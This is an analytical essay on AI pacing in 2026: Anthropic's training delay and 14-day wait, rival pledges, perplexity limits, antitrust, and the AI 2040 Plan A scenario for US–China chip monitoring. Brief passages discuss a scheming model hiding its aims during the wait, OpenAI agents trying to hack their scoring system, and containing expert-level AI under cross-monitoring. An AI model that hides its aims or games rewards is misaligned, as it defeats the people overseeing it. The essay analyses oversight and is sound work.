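How much this slows capabilities work is less clear. AI now does a large share of research at Anthropic, so losing a person may reduce a capabilities team's output less than it would have a year earlier. Some of the safety work done by those who moved may also make the models more capable. Outsiders can't tell how far the balance between safety and capabilities has shifted without knowing how many people now work on each. The evaluators could examine this unless Anthropic rules it out, as it did the planned check of its computing power.

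The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company shift people to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count gives little indication of how serious the issues were, but a company with that many to fix had good reason to work on security before training a model that would be more valuable to steal.

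### Delaying the next model

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei writes that the main purpose of the delay was to improve the security of the models' weights and the quality of their alignment. No incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

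Delaying training is safer than delaying release in one respect, because a model that doesn't exist yet can't escape, deceive its developers or be stolen. Delaying training also fits Christiano's advice that a company with weak security should slow down early.

A delay spent on security might increase the company's expected lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of Chinese developers, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone steals its next model for them and eliminates the lead. Its expected lead is then three months. A six-week delay would cut the six-month lead to about 4.6 months, but the expected lead would still be longer than three months if the extra security lowered the chance of theft below 35 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the extra security wouldn't protect the lead against an American rival that catches up through its own research.

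A good deal of work can continue during the delay. In a footnote that Rojas reports, Amodei says that smaller-scale research and development will continue and "will allow us to make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Anthropic can also keep improving the models it has already pretrained. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and was about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

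The embedded evaluators could settle this by comparing how Anthropic used its chips in November and December with its original schedule. They would find it harder to judge whether the company is right to resume, because "satisfied" is not a test that anyone else can apply, and by January the company will have been falling behind its competitors for six weeks.

### Two weeks before a model helps build the next

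Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. The wait gives the company time to study the new model before it can influence its successors. Such influence is Greenblatt and Larsen's biggest worry about a scheming AI. The decision came weeks after Anthropic announced that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research.

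The cost is small, because the previous model can keep working during the wait. If a new model makes research *m* times as fast as the old one did, waiting *d* days loses the equivalent of *d*(1 − 1/*m*) days of work at the new speed:

| Wait | New model makes research 1.2 times as fast | New model makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days lost | 7 days lost |
| 60 days | 10 days lost | 30 days lost |
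| 90 days | 15 days lost | 45 days lost |

The rule therefore slows the company most when a new model would speed up its research most, which is when the company most needs to be careful. But the wait is only 14 days, so it serves more as a short inspection than as a limit on the company's pace. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. He calls the shorter wait an experiment that may grow longer, and Lotz reports that he presents it as a small first step.

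Two weeks is also too short to gather some kinds of evidence. A model that hides its aims could easily behave well for that long, especially if it can find out how long the wait lasts. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and what counts as research aimed at improving future ones. If an employee uses the new model to repair a program that the training team also uses, that might or might not count. Evaluators could check records of who used the model and for what, if the company shares them.

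### How much of the lead six weeks uses up

Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because the American companies' leads over each other are so short. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic lost the whole six weeks and its rivals didn't slow down, the delay would use up these shares of its lead:

| Size of the lead | Share used up by six weeks |
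|---|---|
| 1 week | All of it, and Anthropic falls 5 weeks behind |
| 3 months | 46% |
| 6 months | 23% |
| 12 months | 12% |

The first row may be closest to where the American companies stood in November, though release dates can hide a larger lead. The last two rows cover Amodei's range for China. On these figures, he is right that the delay is a serious commercial risk, but the delay is also short enough that China would still be well behind if everything else stayed the same.

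The six-week delay looks much smaller compared with the time Amodei says would be useful. It is about 12 per cent of the one extra year he hopes for, and 6 per cent of two. Anthropic could do useful security work in six weeks, but nobody has claimed that is enough to solve alignment.

Anthropic may not lose the full six weeks relative to its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes that safety problems forced OpenAI to slow down by about the same amount during the autumn. If so, the delay may hardly affect which of the two companies is ahead.

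### Still a race

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top" on safety, and is encouraging its rivals to join both races. Mowshowitz thinks the safety gains don't justify the speed, because even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. He argues that the world could easily be worse off if every company reached Anthropic's standard a year sooner but also built superintelligence a year sooner.

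Mowshowitz also uses one of Amodei's concessions against him. In a footnote, Amodei writes that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. A company that believed this could stay slightly behind, publish the same safety techniques and recruit people for the same reasons, while doing less to speed up its rivals. Anthropic's defenders would answer that a company in second place has less influence over the first, and that some safety research needs the most capable models. Neither side has measured how much influence Anthropic would lose by staying behind.

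Amodei replies that the race to the top means setting an example, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that he would stop if he came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but points out that at other times it doesn't.

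Karnofsky's King Lear problem shows a weakness in the promise to stop. Amodei would have to conclude that safe AI is impossible, or at least out of reach, from evidence that is likely to stay ambiguous. A company that stops only once it is convinced of the danger will continue through most of the situations that people worry about.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants a much bigger one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If talks failed, he thinks the American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

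Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. If it needs another year or two, the American companies' lead over China might cover most of that time. If it takes ten years, using a lead carefully can't solve the problem, and six weeks is mainly useful as a signal.

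### A company that sets its own pace

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to the head of the company winning the race deciding how fast it goes. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy gives some support to this complaint. Karpf also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

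That sale, on 19 November, raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic announced the training delay eleven days later. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently weren't alarmed. They may have thought six weeks would cost the company little, or that a reputation for safety would attract customers. Either explanation makes the delay look less like a sacrifice, though the second is also what we would expect in a race to the top.

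Some critics had made a similar charge before Amodei's essays. The Executive Brief reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus dismissed an earlier Anthropic statement about a global pause as cost-free rhetoric, "perfectly timed for the IPO". The economist Luis Garicano pointed out that open-weight models threaten the profits of companies like Anthropic, and that a frightened government might ban them. The November measures are harder to dismiss as cost-free, because a company that moves its senior capabilities researchers and leaves its next model untrained gives up something it could have sold. But cautious measures can also be profitable, and better security would have been good business in any case.

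Anthropic denies that it wants to regulate itself. Amodei asks Congress to impose testing, outside evaluators and limits on speed on every leading developer, and wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they follow the rules. This addresses Karpf's point about voluntary supervision better than the September essay did. But Anthropic would still have influence over the rules, and its rivals would have to adopt practices that it already has.

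According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), Anthropic says it doesn't simply stop because one company's pause would only change who is in front. That is true of a long pause, but the company has now decided that the gain from a six-week pause is worth the risk, so the argument can't rule out every delay. It also doesn't explain why the right length is six weeks rather than three months.

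### Should careful people work at the frontier?

The dispute over Anthropic's strategy is also about whether people who fear AI should help build it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

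At least some of those who stay agree with these critics about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he judges current models to be low-risk. Someone with that estimate can think it wrong to take part, or wrong to leave the work to people who worry less.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses rough numbers to set out the case for staying in the race. Suppose the outcome is good 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and 60 per cent if someone else builds it. If Anthropic keeps going and has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 per cent. That is 10 percentage points higher than if Anthropic stopped alone.

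Taking part also speeds up the race, as Amodei admits. If the extra pressure lowers everyone's chance of a good outcome by more than 10 points, Anthropic should leave the race. The result is even more sensitive to how much safer Anthropic is. If its chance of a good outcome is 65 per cent instead of 80, taking part adds only 2.5 points, and a small acceleration would cancel the benefit. Anthropic's staff have to estimate both numbers themselves, with the bias Karnofsky warned about.

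An individual employee faces a different choice, because the company won't close when one person resigns. If only the most careful employees leave, it continues with less careful ones. *Ten people on the inside* suggests that a few careful employees can matter a great deal, and Anthropic could hardly have moved more than 100 people to safety work if none of its leaders had wanted it. Those who stay can also report a broken promise.

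On the other hand, careful employees give a company their talent and improve its reputation. Someone who works on alignment helps make a model that customers will trust, and may find it easier to stay each year than to decide that a limit has been reached. Public resignations can also draw public attention, which private influence can't. After Coxon left, attention to AI risk rose sharply, which may have made it easier for politicians and companies to talk about slowing down.

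Coxon and Bengio's advice would reduce the danger only if enough people leave to slow the company down or change its policy, and if those who leave don't start or join another competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and an extra competitor usually makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### What rivals did

Within a day, OpenAI promised to match one of Anthropic's steps. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's response to the September essay. He agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. This is the best evidence in these events for the race to the top, because Anthropic adopted a visible practice without waiting for others and its main competitor promised to do the same.

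Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also backed the idea of pacing that day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, had publicly opposed slowing down. NVIDIA sells chips to all the competitors, so it has less to gain from a slower race than any of them.

OpenAI had already taken some precautions because of its own incident. Fortune describes a monitoring system that alerts OpenAI's safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Axios found in September that both companies were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but that neither was stopping.

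No rival is known to have matched the six-week delay or the 14-day wait. Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow that process. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google have kept updating their models frequently.

It is too early to tell whether either company has taken advantage of the delay. The public learned of it only on 30 November, and a company that started a large training run in response would have few results before 2027. By January Anthropic will know more about what its rivals are doing. If one of them has pulled ahead, Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough when it has the most to lose by concluding that they aren't.

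## Agreements between rivals to slow down

Anthropic would face an easier decision in January if its rivals had promised to wait too. AI companies have discussed such promises for years, and in 2026 they began to propose terms. So far, none has accepted a limit on its speed that anyone else can enforce.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made the best-known promise in its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

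A careful leader would benefit a great deal if the company in second place promised to stop competing and help it. The leader could slow down without fear that this rival would overtake it, and it would gain the rival's researchers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the promise would work like low enmity between teams. But it would remove only one competitor, and the less careful ones would keep racing.

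OpenAI also decides for itself whether the other project shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close to success. If it would rather continue, it only has to find that the project fails on one of these points. The wording is also ambiguous when there is a tie. Suppose two companies have both made the promise, and each has a 60 per cent chance of success within two years. The promise could mean that neither has to stop, because neither is ahead, or that each must abandon its own project to help the other's, because both have passed the trigger.

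OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. For much of the time since 2018 it was in the lead, so there was no closer project to assist. Anthropic has since caught up and is probably the most obvious project to assist now. But OpenAI has far more to lose by keeping the promise than it did in 2018, when it was a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Those investors presumably don't expect it to stop competing and assist a rival.

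OpenAI doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the promise, though outsiders have no obvious way to enforce it. The proposals of 2026 are less drastic, since all the leading companies would slow down together and none would have to give up.

### From a petition to an accord

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). This requirement protects Anthropic's position but lets any one of those companies block the pause by refusing.

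The next month, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which eventually had 1,386 signatories. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

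Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI and the chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind. Their names were more remarkable than the request, because these people direct much of the work they were asking for help to slow. John Schulman, the chief scientist of a smaller company, Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI and now head of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

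On 12 September the heads of four rival AI developers went further and endorsed a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12.30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m.

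They had not agreed on what counted as a slower pace. Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed working through, and only the promise to admit outside evaluators was specific enough for anyone to check. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were trying to shape regulation in their own favour or influence the coming election. The challenge was hostile but fair, and both companies have since met part of it. Anthropic delayed its next model, and OpenAI has disclosed that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September.

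The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems
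- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast they may develop AI, which may explain why NVIDIA's Jensen Huang could sign it less than three weeks after publicly opposing a slowdown. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. It creates no new legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of laws later. Basu reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start".

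### A legal speed limit

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposes that the next step be a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators placed in each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. He wants the law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed.

The speed limit, the most concrete of these, would make every company wait, as Anthropic now does, before using a new model for research on future ones. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's 14. A law would affect every leading American company at about the same time, so a careful one could wait without falling behind the others.

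How much time this would gain depends on how many generations of models are still to come. The statistician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei is offering far too little. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks the driver should stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the danger he fears. On that assumption, the waits add up as follows:

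| Wait per model | Longest possible delay over six models | Delay if each new model doubles the speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 60 days | About 12 months | About 6 months |
| 90 days | About 18 months | About 9 months |

The figures in the last column are lower because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels. The legal wait might provide much of that time, but the voluntary one would not.

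A fixed wait for each model also favors large jumps in capability. A company that makes one large jump waits once, while a company that reaches the same level through three small steps waits three times. Small steps are safer because people can study each model before the next one arrives. A well-designed law would therefore have to make the wait longer after a larger jump, which requires a way to measure a model's capability.

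### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggest such a measure. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit that moves only when safeguards improve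 could be strict, but he can't be proved wrong until someone specifies the limit.

The measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. A language model predicts text one fragment at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives the right fragment a probability of 0.5 once and 0.25 the next time, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04 and its perplexity is about 2.8. Its average uncertainty is then the same as that of a choice among 2.8 equally likely fragments.

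OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. It does this after pretraining, before later training teaches the model to reason at length or follow instructions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), adds that an unreleased model is already at 0.73. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that OpenAI's models give to the correct next fragment of code has risen from about 37 to 48 per cent. This change is small for such a large difference in ability, so negotiators would be arguing over hundredths of a point in the loss.

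Perplexity is useful as a limit because a company can measure it before a model has learned to act in the world, when stopping is safer. It also reflects progress that a limit on computing power would miss. If a better algorithm lets a company train the same model with half the chips, the company can improve its models while staying under a computing limit, but their perplexity will still fall. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason, but is not sure it is exactly the right measure. Publishing the figures also put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because its competitors can now see its progress more clearly.

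Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reproduces his comparison of OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index:

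| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

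Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it is. It could, for example, leave the kind of code used in the test out of pretraining and teach it later. Companies also measure loss on different code, so only the trends are comparable. An independent body could use one secret test for every company, but it would have to correct for differences in the size of the fragments companies divide text into, which affect the average loss.

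A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. A model trained with rewards may learn to cheat to get them, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to hack their scoring system.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight models whose base models predict text equally well, capability scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies are similar, which Ivanov doesn't know, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow them less than that, because a company that could advance only through later training would probably put more effort into it than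 these developers did.

Kaplan doesn't reject a shared limit. According to oaoage, he wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to estimate. METR's estimate of the research speedup at Anthropic was so uncertain that no one could have told whether the company was above or below a limit set at twice the old speed.

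### What is binding

By early December 2026, the various attempts stood as follows:

| Attempt | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Help for a careful rival close to AGI | A promise that OpenAI interprets itself |
| Employees' statement, July | Tools for pacing | A request to the US government |
| Endorsements, 12 September | A slower pace | Public statements without terms |
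| White House Accord, 29 September | Controls, audits and board oversight | Signed but voluntary, with no limit on pace |
| Amodei's principles, 30 November | Five elements, including a speed limit | A proposed law, parts of which Anthropic follows voluntarily |
| OpenAI's limits, 30 November | Shared limits on capability | A proposal without a first limit |

Laws such as California's SB 53 do bind the companies, but they require plans and reports and don't restrict speed.

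Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough to make them slow down, their situation is closer to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. This matters because better information can solve a trust dilemma without the penalties that a prisoner's dilemma requires.

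Investors may push the companies towards the prisoner's dilemma. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the September endorsements, and that a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive not to slow down. Yet Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay in November. Investors seem to dislike the prospect of a long industry-wide slowdown more than a short delay at one company.

### Antitrust law and outsiders

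Competitors that agree to delay better products may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, and left any exceptions to Congress.

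Companies can avoid much of the antitrust risk by acting separately. A company can legally slow down after seeing a rival do so, as long as they haven't agreed on it. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones each company could adopt individually. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of OpenAI's own precautions, but much less clear for a mutual promise to hold back models, which is what would protect a careful company from being overtaken. A law like the one Amodei proposes would solve most of the problem, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring.

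Even a lawful agreement has to be checkable. Suppose the speed limit is 75 days and a company secretly uses a new model that doubles the speed of its research. It gains about five weeks of work each time it cheats, which could be more than one American company's entire lead over another. Inspectors would have to know who used the model and for what. Evaluators inside the companies could find this out if they had full access to the records, but so far each company decides what its evaluators may see. Altman and Brockman complain that they have had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow the same standards.

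An agreement also doesn't bind developers who don't join. The six companies behind the White House Accord don't include Thinking Machines or Safe Superintelligence. Schulman and Sutskever signed the July statement, so their companies may be willing to join a deal, but other start-ups could hire researchers frustrated by the slower pace. These companies would still need enormous numbers of chips to catch up, so a government could cover most of them by applying its rules to everyone whose training runs exceed a certain size, at least until better algorithms reduce the need for chips.

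### China and the length of a slowdown

The best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, which limits how long the American companies can slow down by themselves. Amodei writes, in a passage quoted by Berkowitz, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them.

Ivanov's estimate can be used to calculate roughly how long a perplexity limit could last. Suppose the limit cut American progress to 52 per cent of its old speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed. The Chinese developers would gain 0.48 months each month and close a six-month gap in about a year. With Ivanov's range of 35 to 75 per cent, the gap would close in nine months to two years. This assumes that China doesn't depend on copying American models. If it does, it would slow down too, and the lead would last longer.

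Amodei wants an agreement with China. ABC News describes several levels of agreement. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI improves itself. Amodei compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

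Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. This is right if both countries slow down equally. At half speed, China would need a year to make the progress it now makes in six months, so the American lead would last twice as long. But that gives China less reason to sign an agreement. Amodei would also keep the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips. Keeping them protects the time available for safety work and may give China a reason to bargain, but it is hard to present as a friendly gesture.

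Berkowitz noted in September that nobody in China was publicly changing their mind in a similar way. Since then, the two governments have taken one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline could help in an emergency, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a full agreement with China is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in July 2026. Like *AI 2027*, it is a story, but AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

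In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario, explains how its deal between the United States and China works. In the scenario, after several alarming models appear in the late 2020s, the American president decides that AI is out of control and that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to China. The president proposes joint regulation. China agrees because it has the same worries and, since it is losing the race, would prefer an enforced tie.

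Under this agreement, the United States gives up its lead, lets Chinese inspectors into its data centres and shares the resulting AI with the rest of the world. In return, it gets about ten more years to solve alignment and no longer has to fear that China is secretly racing ahead. A leader that expects to build safe superintelligence within its six-month lead would refuse, but one that expects to need years should find the agreement attractive, because such a short lead is of little use to it.

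Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. It relies on controlling chips, much as the nuclear plans of 1946 relied on controlling uranium. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can send inspectors to the factories and allow sales only to licensed customers. They find existing chips through sales records and the huge amounts of electricity that large data centres use. In the scenario, this would locate an estimated 98.5 per cent of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres where each side can monitor what the other is doing.

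The two countries agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. Existing companies continue to train and sell models below it. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at AI about as able as the best human experts, and use huge numbers of copies to work on alignment. Because they don't assume that this AI is trustworthy, they keep it in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and they use AI from other companies and countries to monitor it. This resembles the pause in Greenblatt and Larsen's Plan C, but it lasts for years instead of months. Around 2040, when researchers are confident that they have aligned AI, governments give it control over a few critical functions, such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

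The deal also covers economic growth, since a country that grew much faster than its rival could become dangerous without breaking any rule about AI. If one economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the other by 100 per cent, the first would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years. The countries therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that both can monitor.

### Why Plan A doesn't wait longer

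Alexander gives several reasons for the plan to delay superintelligence by no more than a decade or two. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The nuclear treaties START and New START lasted a few decades between them, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the AI deal collapsed after 50 years, the race would start again with better chips. Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help with, including pandemics and nuclear war.

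The hidden chips set another limit. If China has concealed 1.5 per cent of its chips and progress is proportional to computing power, its secret project would need more than five and a half years to do what all its chips could do in a month. The scenario's writers calculate that such a project would take over a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. But an algorithm ten times as efficient would cut the five and a half years to less than seven months.

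One critic, commenting on the announcement by AI Futures Project, mainly objected that researchers who are free to publish might discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless. The critic would restrict research itself, as governments do for some military technology. Another commenter replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power. If so, controlling chips would also slow that progress. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. One of its authors was open to stronger measures, but worried that restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

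If American and Chinese officials both watched the most sensitive research and kept it secret from everyone else, both governments would know how to build superintelligence efficiently, and each could then do it covertly on a small number of hidden chips. Open research spreads dangerous ideas to more people, but it also makes it less likely that one government knows something the other doesn't.

Other critics want a longer delay. Someone at Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario, would prefer either to gain more than 25 years or to restrict chip supply so heavily that progress slows for 15 to 30 years. Some would use that time to make people more intelligent, to improve their chances of solving alignment. The scenario includes a longer delay as Plan S, and one author says it might even be better than Plan A. The choice depends on whether AI at the level of the best human experts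 can solve alignment in a few years, and on how long two hostile governments can keep an agreement.

The more immediate difficulty is that the technology for monitoring data centres doesn't exist yet. Alexander expects it to take one to two years to prepare, which is two to four times as long as the American lead over China. If the governments began only after a crisis, the United States would have to slow down for at least a year before it could check whether China had done the same. Work on monitoring can start without a treaty, or even agreement that a slowdown is necessary, and the employees asked their government to support this work in July.
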